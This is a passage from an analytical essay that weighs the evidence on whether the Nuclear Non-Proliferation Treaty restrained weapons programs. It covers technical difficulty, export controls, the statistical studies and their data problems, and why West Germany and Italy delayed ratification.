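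But the table also shows that not every state that gave up was unable to finish. South Korea stopped because of the United States, an air strike set Syria back, and Brazil's new civilian leaders had little use for a bomb. Bad management best explains why Libya and Yugoslavia failed, and it explains much of Iraq's slow progress. That is a much smaller group than the six failures Hymans's figures suggest.

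He also argues that the NPT doesn't deserve "the lion's share of the credit" for the slowdown. Inspections and export bans were weak until the early 1990s, yet projects were already failing in the 1970s and 1980s. This is a good argument against crediting inspectors with catching anyone. It is less convincing about the burden of secrecy, because a government that must conceal a project can't hire openly or buy the best equipment, even if inspectors never find it.

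Seven of the ten later projects belonged to countries that were in the treaty for at least part of the time. Of those seven countries, only North Korea got a bomb, and it did so after announcing its withdrawal. Pakistan, South Africa and Brazil stayed outside the treaty throughout their projects, and two of the three got a bomb. With so few cases this proves little, and the countries that stayed out may have wanted a bomb more. But this is the pattern we would expect if membership made the work harder.

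Slow projects are also easier to stop. If foreign governments have a 10 percent chance each year of discovering a secret program, they have a 52 percent chance of finding it within seven years and an 83 percent chance within 17. Poor management slows a program and therefore makes inspections and outside pressure more effective, even if neither changes.

### Whether the technology is still a barrier

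The nuclear engineer R. Scott Kemp thinks the machinery stopped being much of an obstacle decades ago. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp 2014) draws on formerly secret American and British government studies and the history of the gas centrifuge, which enriches uranium by spinning it, in about twenty countries. Kemp concluded that nearly any state could make the basic 1960s type without foreign help or export-controlled goods, and that a secret plant would be very hard to detect. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), a news summary of the article, reports that 14 countries had managed it with minimal technical and human resources.

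If Kemp is right, most countries don't have a bomb mainly because they don't want one enough. Italy and Sweden, for example, developed centrifuges on their own but never built weapons. In an interview for MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp said that most such countries have stopped short of building weapons and seem satisfied with having the ability in case they need it. He wants governments to rely less on controlling technology and do more to address the threats and the desire for status that lead states to seek a bomb.

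Kemp accepts that a state must know how to run a research program, and that Libya and possibly Iraq did not. He and Hymans therefore both think organization matters more than access to equipment. But Hymans expects most developing countries to struggle with organization, while Kemp expects only a small group to.

Kemp and Hymans disagree partly because they studied different countries. Some of Kemp's were industrial countries developing centrifuges with no weapons program to hide, which is easier than building a bomb against foreign opposition. Hymans's had all decided to build a bomb, and many were under pressure to stop. Neither group is a good guide to what would happen if a well-run, middle-income country decided to build a bomb in secret.

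*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) argues that monitoring has worked largely because bomb material is hard to acquire and large nuclear plants are hard to hide. It warns that AI and new manufacturing methods may weaken both obstacles.

### What foreign help adds

If the bomb is hard to build, countries that get help from one that already knows how should be more likely to succeed. Kroenig tested this on data from 1945 to 2000. He counted help as sensitive if it involved designing or building a weapon, supplying a significant amount of weapons-grade material, or building plants to enrich uranium or extract plutonium. Ordinary power reactors and scientific exchanges didn't count. He found twelve recipients of sensitive help.

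After allowing for wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances and several other factors, Kroenig estimated that sensitive nuclear help raised a state's risk of acquiring nuclear weapons by 711 percent, to about eight times the risk without it. Among the 18 countries that had weapons programs, the estimated increase was 338 percent. Industry had an even larger effect, as a state that made its own steel and could generate a good deal of electricity had roughly thirty times the risk of a state without that capacity.

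These percentages come from very few events. Nine countries acquired the bomb in those years, and only China, Israel and Pakistan had received sensitive help. Nine other countries received such help but had no bomb by 2000, though one of them, North Korea, built one later.

Suppliers may also have helped the governments that most wanted a bomb. Kroenig tried to correct for differences between recipients and other states by matching each recipient with a similar country, which raised his estimate to over 1,200 percent. But he couldn't match them on how much they wanted a bomb. Comparing only states with programs comes closer, and the estimated effect is about half as large as in the full data.

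His main models also leave out treaty membership. China, Israel and Pakistan built their bombs outside the treaty, while Taiwan, Iraq, Iran and Libya received sensitive help as members and did not build one. Some of the apparent effect of help might therefore come from being outside the treaty, or from the determination that kept a state outside.

At about the same time, Fuhrmann made the broader argument that ordinary civilian cooperation, such as agreements to supply reactors and train engineers, also makes a weapons program more likely, especially in a state that feels threatened. If he is right, the NPT's promise of help with nuclear energy undermines its ban on the bomb.

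*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* takes the opposite side, disputing an old belief. In the 1970s Victor Gilinsky, an American nuclear regulator, called nuclear energy "the quickest, cheapest, and least risky route to nuclear weapons". But a civilian program also brings in inspectors and makes a country depend on foreign fuel, which suppliers can cut off. Nuclear cooperation could therefore make a bomb easier to build but riskier to pursue, and the overall effect would depend on how much the government wanted one.

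### Export controls

Article III makes exporters insist on safeguards when they sell specialized nuclear equipment, but it doesn't list the equipment. In 1971 a group of supplier states, known as the Zangger Committee after its Swiss chairman, began drawing up a list. Selling anything on it requires inspections. The committee exists to interpret Article III, so its controls are an effect of the treaty.

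The Nuclear Suppliers Group is less clearly a product of the treaty. Its members, including France, which did not join the treaty until 1992, began meeting in 1975 in response to India's nuclear test. They agreed to hold back on selling enrichment and plutonium plants even to buyers that accepted inspections, which goes further than the NPT requires. In 1992, after the discovery of Iraq's program, they added controls on equipment with both nuclear and ordinary uses. The group decides by consensus and can't punish a member that ignores its guidelines.

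American officials wanted such controls before the treaty. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) describes a contractor's report that a small secret centrifuge plant would not be too difficult to build. In 1960, according to the National Security Archive, the secretary of state and the head of the Atomic Energy Commission tried to get Western European allies to put centrifuge research under secrecy and export controls. So some controls would probably have existed without the NPT.

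Kroenig's list offers a rough test of whether the treaty restrained suppliers. Ten of his twelve recipients got their first sensitive nuclear help after the treaty entered into force, so export controls clearly did not stop all such help. But in eight of those ten cases the supplier was France, China or Pakistan, all outside the treaty at the time. Only Italy's help to Iraq and West Germany's to Brazil came from members. Members such as the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had plenty of nuclear technology to sell but do not appear among the suppliers after 1970.

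That could be another selection effect, since governments that wanted to sell freely had a reason to stay out of the treaty. The superpowers also had their own reasons not to spread the bomb. Still, neither France nor China appears on the list as the first supplier to any new recipient after joining in 1992, which at least fits the idea that membership changed what they sold.

If Kemp is right, export controls did little to stop the spread of basic centrifuges, whoever deserves credit for them. He still thinks the controls help keep more advanced centrifuges from spreading and block other ways of making bomb material. They probably mattered most in the 1970s, when countries were trying to buy whole plutonium plants abroad, though South Korea and Taiwan stopped because of American pressure.

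### Which countries difficulty can explain

Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, count 31 countries that had nuclear latency at some time between 1939 and 2012. Whitlark and Mehta (2019), in *Hedging Our Bets*, count 32, defining latency as an operating capability to enrich uranium or extract plutonium. Both counts include countries that have since closed their enrichment or plutonium extraction plants. Ten of the countries built a bomb, so about twenty completed what is usually the hardest step without building one.

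Some popular estimates are higher and much less rigorous. Sagan (2010) criticizes a Greenpeace statement that 35 to 40 countries could build a bomb within several months. Hymans also doubts the common claim that more than 40 could build one within a few years, because a country can own the right machinery and still run a weapons project badly.

Even so, difficulty can't explain why those twenty or so countries have no bomb. Fuhrmann, in *Influence Without Arms* (2024), names Brazil, Germany and Japan among the states that have the technology to build one and choose not to. Some scholars once expected that any country able to build a bomb would eventually do so, but most of these countries have not.

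Difficulty does help to explain why Libya and Yugoslavia tried to build a bomb and made little progress. It may also explain part of why Israel got one and Egypt did not. In 1958 Israel had little more than a small research reactor. France then built it a large reactor and a plutonium plant, and Israel had a bomb by 1967. Egypt asked the Soviet Union and China for help in the 1960s, and both refused. Egypt had other reasons to give up, but without a supplier it never got close enough to a bomb to show whether those reasons would have stopped it.

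Most of the treaty's members have never had an enrichment or plutonium plant and have never tried to build a bomb. Nobody can tell how many would have tried if it had been easy. They would almost certainly have stayed unarmed for some time without the treaty, so their compliance is poor evidence that the treaty caused restraint. Its effect could be seen in the twenty or so countries that were able to build a bomb, and in those that began a program and might have finished it if they had been able to buy what they needed and work in the open.

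## What the statistical studies show

Case histories can't easily separate the treaty's effect from the effects of threats, alliances and technical ability, because all of these affected the same few countries. Since the early 2000s, political scientists have tried to separate them using data on nearly every state. Their results conflict, and even the best studies depend on the histories of about a dozen governments.

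### How the data work

Most of these studies use country-year data, in which each row describes one country in one year, such as Brazil in 1975. The columns record whether the country was seeking a bomb that year, whether it belonged to the NPT, and other factors that might matter, such as its wealth, rivals and allies. A statistical model then estimates how strongly each factor is related to the chance of a weapons program when the others are held constant.

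Researchers must decide how to classify countries' nuclear weapons programs. Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, built a data set that distinguishes stages on the way to a bomb. PNNL, an American government laboratory, lists its categories as not interested, exploring, pursuing and acquiring. The laboratory's analysts treated these classifications as correct when they tested their own forecasting model on past years.

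Jo and Gartzke (2006), in *Codebook and Data Notes for "Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation"*, record only whether a state had a weapons program and whether it had the bomb. They date a program from the year the country's top leader authorized it, if that year is known. For secret programs, they use the year in which nuclear activity noticeably increased. They therefore date Iraq's program from 1973, when it opened talks to buy reactors from France. They count 21 states that had a program at some point, including Germany and Japan during the Second World War.

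They also score each state's ability to build a bomb from 0 to 7, with one point each for uranium, metallurgists, chemical engineers, nuclear engineers, specialists in electronics and explosives, nitric acid and electricity. Nobody has worldwide counts of such specialists, so the score relies on stand-ins. For example, a country that makes steel or aluminum counts as having metallurgists. The score is crude, but it keeps a researcher from comparing Sweden with a country that has no industry.

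### The first results

Singh and Way used hazard models, which estimate the chance that something happens in a given year if it hasn't happened yet. They found that nuclear proliferation was strongly associated with economic development, outside threats, the lack of a great power's protection and weak ties to the world economy. These results fit the arguments about alliances and outward-looking governments at least as well as any argument about the treaty.

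Jo and Gartzke found in *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2007) that states that had joined the NPT were less likely to start weapons programs, but that the treaty had not deterred proliferation across the international system. A treaty that only screened its members would produce both results, as in the invented example of 100 states. The system-wide finding is weaker than the one about members, though, because any measure of the treaty's worldwide reach has only one value a year, as Kaplow's trend in violations does. That measure also rose over the same decades in which nuclear technology spread, so the effects of the two could mask each other.

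Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016), in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, counted 13 quantitative studies that looked at the treaty. Six found that it was associated with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

The 7–6 split against the treaty can't be read as a simple vote, because the 13 studies cover much of the same history and often use the same data. A result that isn't statistically significant may also mean only that there were too few weapons programs to detect an effect. The six favorable results could arise solely because states already inclined to forgo nuclear weapons were more likely to join the treaty.

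### How Fuhrmann and Lupu dealt with selection

Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to compare members with non-members that had been equally likely to join. They estimated each state's general attitude to treaties from its record on about 280 other agreements. The technique comes from research on legislatures, where scholars place politicians on a scale according to who votes with whom. Here, ratifying a treaty counts as a yes vote, so states that ratify the same treaties end up near each other. Fuhrmann and Lupu then used each state's position to estimate how likely it was to ratify the NPT.

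They then matched country-years, which is better than comparing states as different as Luxembourg and Pakistan. Suppose the model gives each of two states an 80 percent chance of belonging to the NPT in 1980, and they have similar rivals, allies and industry. If only one is a member, they make a useful pair. Matching typically discards members that no non-member resembles, because they provide little basis for comparison.

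Finally, they ran a logit model on the matched rows for 1970 to 2000. A logit model deals in odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A 20 percent chance is odds of 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. If *p* is the chance that a state is pursuing a bomb in a given year, the model says

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = a + b × (member) + other terms

where "member" is 1 for a state in the treaty and 0 for one outside it. Fuhrmann and Lupu estimated b at −1.892. Raising the number *e*, about 2.718, to that power gives 0.15, so a member's odds of pursuing a bomb were about 15 percent of those of a similar state outside the treaty.

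They also calculated that a state at high risk of seeking the bomb had a 6.65 percent chance per year of pursuing it outside the treaty and a 1.14 percent chance inside it. Danny Bressler's CSIS essay, *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, gives these as the figures for non-members and members in general, but for most states the chance is far below either figure.

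When Fuhrmann and Lupu used Jo and Gartzke's dates for weapons programs, the odds ratio rose from about 0.15 to about 0.39. The treaty still seemed to help, but much less. The next table applies both ratios to three hypothetical states.

| Yearly chance of pursuit outside the treaty | Inside, if the ratio is 0.15 | Inside, if the ratio is 0.39 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.6% | 8.9% |
| 5% | 0.8% | 2.0% |
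| 0.1% | 0.015% | 0.04% |

The treaty cuts the odds of pursuit by the same proportion in the bottom row as in the top row, but the reduction hardly matters in the bottom row, since such a state would take centuries to start a weapons program. The top row matters much more, and there a treaty member's chance of pursuit is two and a half times as high with one set of dates as with the other.

The model estimates the chance that a state is pursuing a bomb in a given year, whether that is the first year of its program or the ninth. The 6.65 percent yearly figure is therefore not simply the chance that a state starts a program.

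### What other treaties reveal about the bomb

Matching countries on their treaty habits works only if those habits are related to their nuclear intentions. A government's record on whaling, copyright and refugee treaties probably reflects its attitude to international rules, but the link to its military's interest in nuclear weapons is less clear.

One of the study's own results adds to the doubt. If the measure of preferences captured reluctance to build a bomb, states with higher scores should have pursued one less often, but in Fuhrmann and Lupu's model higher scores are associated with more pursuit.

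One possible reason is that big industrial countries join many treaties and can also build bombs. Another is more damaging to the design. Suppose that, judging by their other treaties, 100 states have an 80 percent chance of joining and another 100 have a 20 percent chance. Ten states in each group want the bomb, and all 20 stay out of the treaty.

| | Members | Non-members | Non-members that want the bomb |
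|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 80 | 20 | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Low score | 20 | 80 | 10 of 80 (12.5%) |

No member in this example wants the bomb, so the treaty has no effect on anyone. Yet a researcher who matched members with non-members of the same score would find a large difference in both groups. Among non-members, pursuit of the bomb would also rise with the score, as it did in the real data. A government that joins nearly every treaty except this one probably stays out for a reason related to nuclear weapons. India and Brazil, which joined many other agreements while denouncing the NPT as unfair, are plausible examples.

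Matching on the other variables should reduce this problem, since states with nuclear rivals and a strong industry are more likely to want a bomb. Fuhrmann and Lupu acknowledge that their measure of preferences is imperfect, and they tested how strong a hidden difference would have to be to explain their result.

The test uses matched pairs of states, only one of which joined the treaty. If the matching worked, either state in a pair was equally likely to be the one that joined. A hidden factor, such as a secret wish for the bomb, would make one more likely to join than the other. Fuhrmann and Lupu report bounds of 3.4 and 6.7. With a bound of 3.4, a hidden factor could undermine the result only if it multiplied the odds of joining by at least 3.4, giving one state in the pair a 77 percent chance of being the joiner instead of 50 percent. With a bound of 6.7, that chance would be 87 percent.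 The hidden factor would also have to be strongly related to pursuing the bomb.

These numbers are less reassuring here than they would be in many other fields. In a medical study, a hidden factor that multiplied the odds of taking a drug by 6.7 would be hard to overlook. Here the factor that matters is whether a government wants nuclear weapons. It probably has a large effect on the odds of joining, since the treaty is a promise not to have them. In the invented example of 100 states, not wanting the bomb multiplied the odds of joining by 76.

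Bressler is more impressed by the sensitivity test. He reasonably thinks that the study is strong statistical evidence that the treaty had a large effect if the bias from missing variables is limited. He also gives a good reason to doubt that the bias is limited, which is that governments that want a bomb have an incentive to hide the information the model lacks.

### Programs that came before the treaty

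The model treats membership as something that might affect weapons programs. But a program can also keep a state out of the treaty.

Israel is the clearest case of a state that stayed out of the NPT because it already had a bomb. Jo and Gartzke date its program from 1955, and it could assemble a bomb by about 1966, two years before the treaty opened for signature. Yet in a data set that starts in 1970, every year of Israel's program looks like evidence that being outside the treaty makes states more likely to pursue weapons.

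Dropping programs that began before 1970 wouldn't solve the problem. According to Jo and Gartzke, India's prime minister authorized a nuclear explosive project in 1964, and his successor canceled it in 1966. Scientists kept working on explosives without official approval from 1967 to 1971, and the government authorized a second project in 1972. India refused to join the treaty between the two projects. The government probably refused because it wanted to keep the option of building nuclear explosives, though the refusal came before the second project was authorized and might have caused it.

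South Africa's program has the same problem, since Jo and Gartzke date its start to 1971, a year after the treaty took effect. Researchers often record membership one year before pursuit to get cause and effect in the right order, but this would not help with a government that was planning ahead.

Histories of individual countries are a useful check, because a country's own past is a better comparison than a neighbor's record. By Jo and Gartzke's dates, Taiwan and North Korea both joined during a weapons program and continued it. South Korea ended its program in the year it ratified, after American pressure. Sweden, South Africa, Argentina and Brazil joined after their programs had ended, while Iraq, Iran, Romania and Yugoslavia started programs after joining. Joining the treaty is not the obvious explanation for any of the 21 states giving up a program.

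This is poor evidence for the treaty, though it doesn't refute it. Membership could still have stopped programs from starting.

### How many cases there are

About 7 percent of the country-years in Fuhrmann and Lupu's study count as pursuit. That sounds like plenty of evidence, since 7 percent of several thousand rows is a few hundred. (It is also about as high as the chance for a high-risk state outside the treaty, most likely because a few countries had programs nearly all the time and raise the average.)

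The rows come from very few countries. The table below counts the years from 1970 to 2000 in which each state had a nuclear weapons program by Jo and Gartzke's dates. It leaves out the five states the treaty allows to have nuclear weapons. The year a country joined counts as a year inside the treaty.

| Country | Program | Years outside the treaty | Years inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | from 1955 | 31 | 0 |
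| India | from 1972 | 29 | 0 |
| Pakistan | from 1972 | 29 | 0 |
| South Africa | 1971–1990 | 20 | 0 |
| Argentina | 1976–1990 | 15 | 0 |
| Brazil | 1978–1990 | 13 | 0 |
| South Korea | 1971–1975 | 4 | 1 |
| North Korea | from 1982 | 3 | 16 |
| Iraq | 1973–2002 | 0 | 28 |
| Iran | 1974–1978, from 1984 | 0 | 22 |
| Romania | 1981–1989 | 0 | 9 |
| Taiwan | 1967–1976 | 0 | 7 |
| Yugoslavia | 1982–1987 | 0 | 6 |
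| **Total** | | **144** | **89** |

The data cover 233 program-years but only 13 countries. Pakistan's program in 1985 adds little evidence beyond what 1984 provides, since governments rarely reconsider such a program from scratch each year. *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies* (Solingen and Malnight 2023) makes this point about the whole field, where researchers have tried to make up for the shortage of cases by multiplying observations that aren't truly independent in time or space.

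The countries aren't independent of one another either. Brazil expanded its program in response to Argentina's, and both countries gave up their programs in a joint declaration in November 1990. India and Pakistan both started their programs in 1972. Researchers can adjust their margins of error for repeated observations of the same country, but adjusting for a rivalry is harder.

Israel, India and Pakistan account for 89 of the 144 program-years outside the treaty. The contrast between members and non-members therefore depends heavily on these three countries, all of which had dangerous enemies. By 2000 only Cuba, India, Israel and Pakistan were still outside, so a member in that year could be matched only with one of those four or with an observation from an earlier year.

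Counting program starts avoids some of the repetition. By Jo and Gartzke's dates, 12 programs started or restarted between the treaty's entry into force and 2000, seven in non-member states and five in member states. In 1977 there were about two members for every non-member. If that ratio had held throughout, and members and non-members had been equally likely to start a program, we would expect about four of the 12 starts to be in non-members. Seven or more would happen by chance about 7 percent of the time.

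That is suggestive, but it falls just short of the usual 5 percent standard in social science. It also depends on how South Korea is classified, since it had signed the treaty but not ratified it when its program began. If South Korea counts as inside, the split is six and six, and chance alone would produce at least six starts outside about 18 percent of the time. The two-to-one ratio probably makes the treaty look better than it should, since more than half of the starts came before 1977, when a larger share of states were still outside. This rough count ignores threats and ability, so it can't replace Fuhrmann and Lupu's model, but it does show that a small change in the data can decide whether a result is significant.

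### Disagreements over dates

Montgomery and Sagan (2009), in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*, list the difficulty of dating programs first among five serious problems with this research. Start and end dates are ambiguous, and researchers rarely checked whether their findings held up with different dates. Fuhrmann and Lupu did check, and found that the estimated ratio moves from 0.15 to 0.39 when the dates change.

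Several of Jo and Gartzke's decisions affect what a study finds about the treaty:

- **Libya** has no program in their data. Hymans dates one from 1970 and has it lasting 33 years, and Libya was a treaty member from 1975. Adding it would put another 26 program-years inside the treaty, an increase of nearly 30 percent.
- **Taiwan's** program ends in 1976, although its scientists resumed weapons-related work in the 1980s. This also makes members look better behaved than they were.
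- **Iraq's** runs until 2002, although Hymans ends it with the Gulf War in 1991. This makes members look worse.
- **South Korea's** ends in 1975, the year of ratification, although it didn't cancel its French plutonium contract until January 1976 and some research went on after that. If a coder takes ratification as a sign that a program has ended, the data will show that ratification ends programs.

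Jo and Gartzke's choice to treat a program as continuing after a state has the bomb has a larger effect than any of these. If pursuit ended with the first weapon, all of Israel's years would drop out, along with the later years of India, Pakistan and South Africa. By Jo and Gartzke's estimates of when those states first had the bomb, the total outside the treaty would fall from 144 program-years to 74, while the total inside would stay at 89. Either definition is reasonable, but a reader who sees only the final estimate wouldn't know how much depended on the choice.

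Montgomery and Sagan also criticize researchers for using poor proxies for the nonproliferation regime and omitting factors such as prestige and bureaucratic power. A variable that records membership as 0 or 1 is a poor proxy because it gives the same value to a member under full inspection and a member with no IAEA safeguards agreement. If inspections account for much of the treaty's effect, this variable probably understates the effect of full membership and overstates the effect of signing alone.

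Better data would not settle everything. Sagan (2011), in *The Causes of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, reviewed the statistical studies and the comparative case studies. He thought they had improved understanding of why governments seek or renounce the bomb but left serious gaps, and he still set out competing theories of what the NPT does.

### Whether anything predicts the bomb

Bell (2016), in *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation*, tested 31 variables that earlier studies had considered significant, using three techniques. Extreme bounds analysis reruns a model with many combinations of other variables to check whether a result holds. Cross-validation fits a model to part of the data and tests its predictions on the rest. Random forests combine the results of many decision trees, each of which splits the data by yes-or-no questions. They can detect patterns that an ordinary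 model misses.

Bell found that only a minority of the variables explained the existing pattern of proliferation well, and that even fewer helped predict proliferation. He concluded that the findings of this research are more tentative than scholars typically understand. Solingen and Malnight replied that most experts understood this well, and added that by his account the field has many more explanations than cases.

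This should lower confidence in any single estimate, including the figure of 0.15. But NPT membership may still affect proliferation even if it predicts it poorly. In a town where nearly everyone is vaccinated, vaccination status won't help much in predicting who falls ill, because it varies so little. Likewise, nearly every state has been in the NPT since the mid-1990s.

Solingen and Malnight also doubt that the variables measure what they are supposed to. Researchers often use trade as a share of a country's economy to test the idea that outward-looking governments avoid the bomb. South Korea's Park Chung-hee adopted an outward-looking strategy in 1964, when the country traded very little, so that measure would not have shown the change. Solingen and Malnight object, too, that most models estimate one average effect for each variable and leave out combinations of variables. This is a particular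 problem for studying the treaty, because if inspections change the decisions only of governments that moderately want a bomb, the average effect across Luxembourg, Sweden and Iraq would not match the effect in any of them.

The treaty's effect may also vary over time. In *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation* (2024), Kaplow fitted models to a moving window of years and tested how well each predicted proliferation in other periods. He found that the factors behind proliferation have changed since 1945. He had expected this because technology has become easier to get, the strategic environment has shifted and the nonproliferation regime has come into being. These changes happened over the same decades, so we can't tell from his result how much each contributed. But an estimate based on data from 1970 to 2000 may be a poor guide to the treaty's effect today.

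### Whether the question has a statistical answer

Bressler thinks the treaty's effect may be impossible to identify from these data, however good they become. He imagines three kinds of country that join. One never wanted a bomb. Another did, but joins under pressure and then finds a program too risky. The third joins under leaders who don't want a bomb, and later leaders who do want one find leaving too conspicuous. All three have the same entry in the data, and all three have a reason to claim they never wanted a bomb.

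Ideally, states would have been assigned to the treaty at random, and a later difference in weapons programs between members and nonmembers would be good evidence of what membership did. Without random assignment, economists look for an instrumental variable, something that pushes states to join but has no other effect on whether they build a bomb. Bressler hopes that someone may find one. American diplomatic pressure brought many states into the treaty, but it doesn't qualify because Washington also pressed the same governments directly about their weapons programs.

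He borrows a term from the economists Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke, who call a question "fundamentally unidentified" if no experiment, even an imaginary one, could answer it. The effect of a state's own membership doesn't quite fit that description, because a lottery for membership could have measured it, but no such lottery was held.

The effect of the treaty's existence is harder to estimate than the effect of membership. Even if membership had been assigned by lottery, a study would still be comparing members with non-members in a world that has the treaty, and the treaty may restrain non-members too, through export controls and unarmed neighbors. If it restrains both groups, the difference between them will be smaller than its full effect. Fuhrmann and Lupu's estimate could therefore be too high because of selection and too low because of the treaty's effect on non-members,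 and the data do not show which error is larger.

Controlling for other factors can create a similar problem. Robert Brown and Kaplow found in 2014 that states receiving IAEA help related to the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to seek nuclear weapons. Such help is one of the benefits of membership, so a model that holds it constant leaves out any effect membership has through that help, while a model without this control includes it. Both approaches are legitimate, but they estimate different effects. The same is true of controls for trade and alliances if joining the treaty improves a country's access to them.

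Bressler still considers Fuhrmann and Lupu's study the most credible statistical answer, and that seems right. It makes a modest effect of membership more likely than the raw comparison does, because it removes some of the difference between states inclined to join treaties and other states. The size of the effect is much less certain, because the estimate depends on which dates the researcher uses, on a few countries that refused to join, and on a measure of preferences that doesn't capture what governments hid.

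The data are weakest on the governments that matter most to the argument. A government that wanted a bomb, joined under pressure and never started a program is coded as zero in every year, just like one that never wanted a bomb, such as Luxembourg. Bressler suggests using detailed histories to learn what such governments wanted. Secrecy limits these histories too, but a cabinet's private argument over whether to ratify can at least show that somebody thought the country was giving something up.

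## Why West Germany, Italy, Japan, Australia and Switzerland ratified

West Germany, Italy, Japan, Australia and Switzerland were industrial democracies that could probably have built a bomb within a decade or so of deciding to. All five signed the NPT shortly before it took effect but delayed ratifying it, and for early signatories only ratification made the treaty binding. Their private arguments over whether to ratify are especially useful evidence. Officials argued about the delay in cabinets, committees and embassies, and many of the records are now public.

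| Country | Signed | Ratified | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | January 1969 | May 1975 | 6 years 3 months |
| Switzerland | November 1969 | March 1977 | 7 years 3 months |
| West Germany | November 1969 | May 1975 | 5 years 5 months |
| Japan | February 1970 | June 1976 | 6 years 4 months |
| Australia | February 1970 | January 1973 | 2 years 11 months |

Ratification only recorded restraint if a government had already decided on it, but may have settled the question if it was still open. Ratification might also have closed off a nuclear option that some of a government's leaders still found attractive. That would be the strongest evidence that the treaty caused restraint, provided those leaders might otherwise have pursued nuclear weapons.

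### West Germany

In 1954 West Germany promised its allies that it would not make nuclear weapons on its own soil, but this left it other ways to get them. A few years later it told NATO that it planned to produce nuclear weapons jointly with France and Italy. Charles de Gaulle ended that project after he returned to power in France. West Germany then hoped for a share in a NATO nuclear fleet, but the United States dropped the idea in the mid-1960s.

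West German politicians objected that the NPT would give their country a permanently lower status than Britain and France, and that it might rule out a nuclear force for a future united Europe. West German industry feared that IAEA inspectors would carry away trade secrets, while competitors in the nuclear-armed states faced no inspections. West Germany and Italy also resisted a treaty without an end date, which is partly why the NPT first ran for only 25 years.

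Debs and Monteiro expect protection to reduce an ally's desire for a bomb. Gerzhoy's *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015) suggests, based on West Germany's pursuit of the bomb from 1954 to 1969, that protection may not be enough and the protector may also have to threaten to abandon its ally. West Germany was very exposed to such a threat because the Soviet army was on its border and its main defense was well over 200,000 American troops.

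This explains West Germany's lack of alternatives better than its decision to sign. In January 1969 President Nixon told his National Security Council that he wanted no "arm twisting" of other states over the NPT, and his adviser Henry Kissinger remarked that leaving the Germans alone would help them. West Germany signed that November, a month after Willy Brandt became chancellor and began seeking better relations with the Soviet bloc. Earlier American threats may have influenced Brandt's choice, but the immediate cause seems to have been a new government with different aims.

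The argument over inspections took longer to settle. In 1973 the IAEA and Euratom, the European Community's atomic agency, agreed that Euratom would keep its own inspectors and the IAEA would verify their work. West Germany's parliament then approved the treaty. The agreement could not take effect until all the Euratom members it covered had joined, so West Germany ratified on the same day as Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg.

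West Germany had therefore mostly settled on restraint by 1969, and ratification recorded that decision. The treaty probably mattered more during the 1960s, when it gave Washington a specific promise to demand. Within two months of ratifying, West Germany agreed to sell Brazil enrichment and plutonium technology, under inspection, so ratification didn't make it a cautious exporter. But when the two German states prepared to reunite in 1990, they repeated the promise not to have nuclear weapons.

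### What India's test changed

India's nuclear test on 18 May 1974 at first strengthened the treaty's opponents in Italy and Japan. *The smiling Buddha effect* (O'Mahoney 2020) uses declassified American documents to argue that the test ended up pushing both countries toward ratification, because it changed what their nuclear suppliers demanded.

Five days after India's nuclear test in May 1974, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger ordered a review of whether the United States should start pressing states to join the treaty. At a staff meeting in August, he doubted that Washington could make anyone ratify. Fred Ikle, head of the American arms control agency, said Italy and Japan were close to a decision, and that hinting that nuclear supplies might depend on membership could be enough to persuade them.

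Canada went further because India had made the plutonium for its nuclear test in a Canadian reactor. By the end of 1974, Canada was making ratification a condition of new nuclear sales, including the one to South Korea. Theories about superpower self-interest don't explain this policy, since Canada had no bomb and no superpower rivalry to manage.

O'Mahoney points out that West Germany's parliament had already voted for the treaty before India's nuclear test, although some historians credit American encouragement after the test for the country's ratification. The Dutch parliament had also voted for the treaty before the test.

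### Italy

Italy's resistance to ratification came mainly from two senior diplomats, Roberto Gaja, the top official at the foreign ministry, and Roberto Ducci, who ran its political department. The 1973 Euratom agreement had cleared the way for Italy to ratify, but India's nuclear test gave the two men new arguments against it. Articles by Gaja and the nuclear specialist Achille Albonetti, along with a collection of essays that included a call for an Italian bomb, set off weeks of argument in the press. Ducci told foreign diplomats that the test had made it harder to send the treaty to parliament.

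But Italy needed nuclear power. Oil prices had soared after the 1973 embargo, and the state electricity company wanted American loans for an expansion that included four nuclear plants. In January 1975 Ikle warned an Italian diplomat that Congress might make trouble over credits and nuclear cooperation if Italy stayed out of the treaty. The diplomat complained that everyone was pressuring his country. In March the Canadian prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, told Italian leaders in Rome that Canada would seriously consider their request for uranium only after they ratified.

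Italy then asked its partners to waive the clause that limited the Euratom inspection agreement to NPT members. This would have given Italy the inspections its suppliers wanted without requiring it to promise not to build a bomb. Its partners refused, but the request suggests that inspections were no longer the main obstacle and that some officials wanted to avoid the promise itself.

The Italian Senate approved the treaty on 23 April 1975. Prime Minister Aldo Moro explained privately that Western suppliers had "unmistakably conditioned" uranium deliveries on ratification. Gaja and Ducci never changed their minds about the treaty. According to the American ambassador, the pressure worked because it made their political superiors notice the possible consequences of further delay. When Gaja became ambassador to Washington that summer, he used his first meeting to make sure Italy would keep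 receiving fuel.

Italy ratified in return for uranium and loans, and so gave up the option of building a bomb, which a few officials still wanted to keep open. Nothing in this history suggests that Moro's cabinet was considering building one. Italy's ratification is therefore good evidence that outside pressure can make a reluctant state join the treaty, but much weaker evidence that Italy would otherwise have armed.

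It's also unclear how much India's test sped up Italy's ratification. O'Mahoney shows convincingly that the suppliers' demands overcame Italian resistance, but the test had also strengthened that resistance. Without it, Gaja and Ducci would have had a weaker case against ratifying, and Italy might have ratified in 1974 or 1975 anyway under the Euratom agreement, though Canada would also have had less reason to press.

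### Japan

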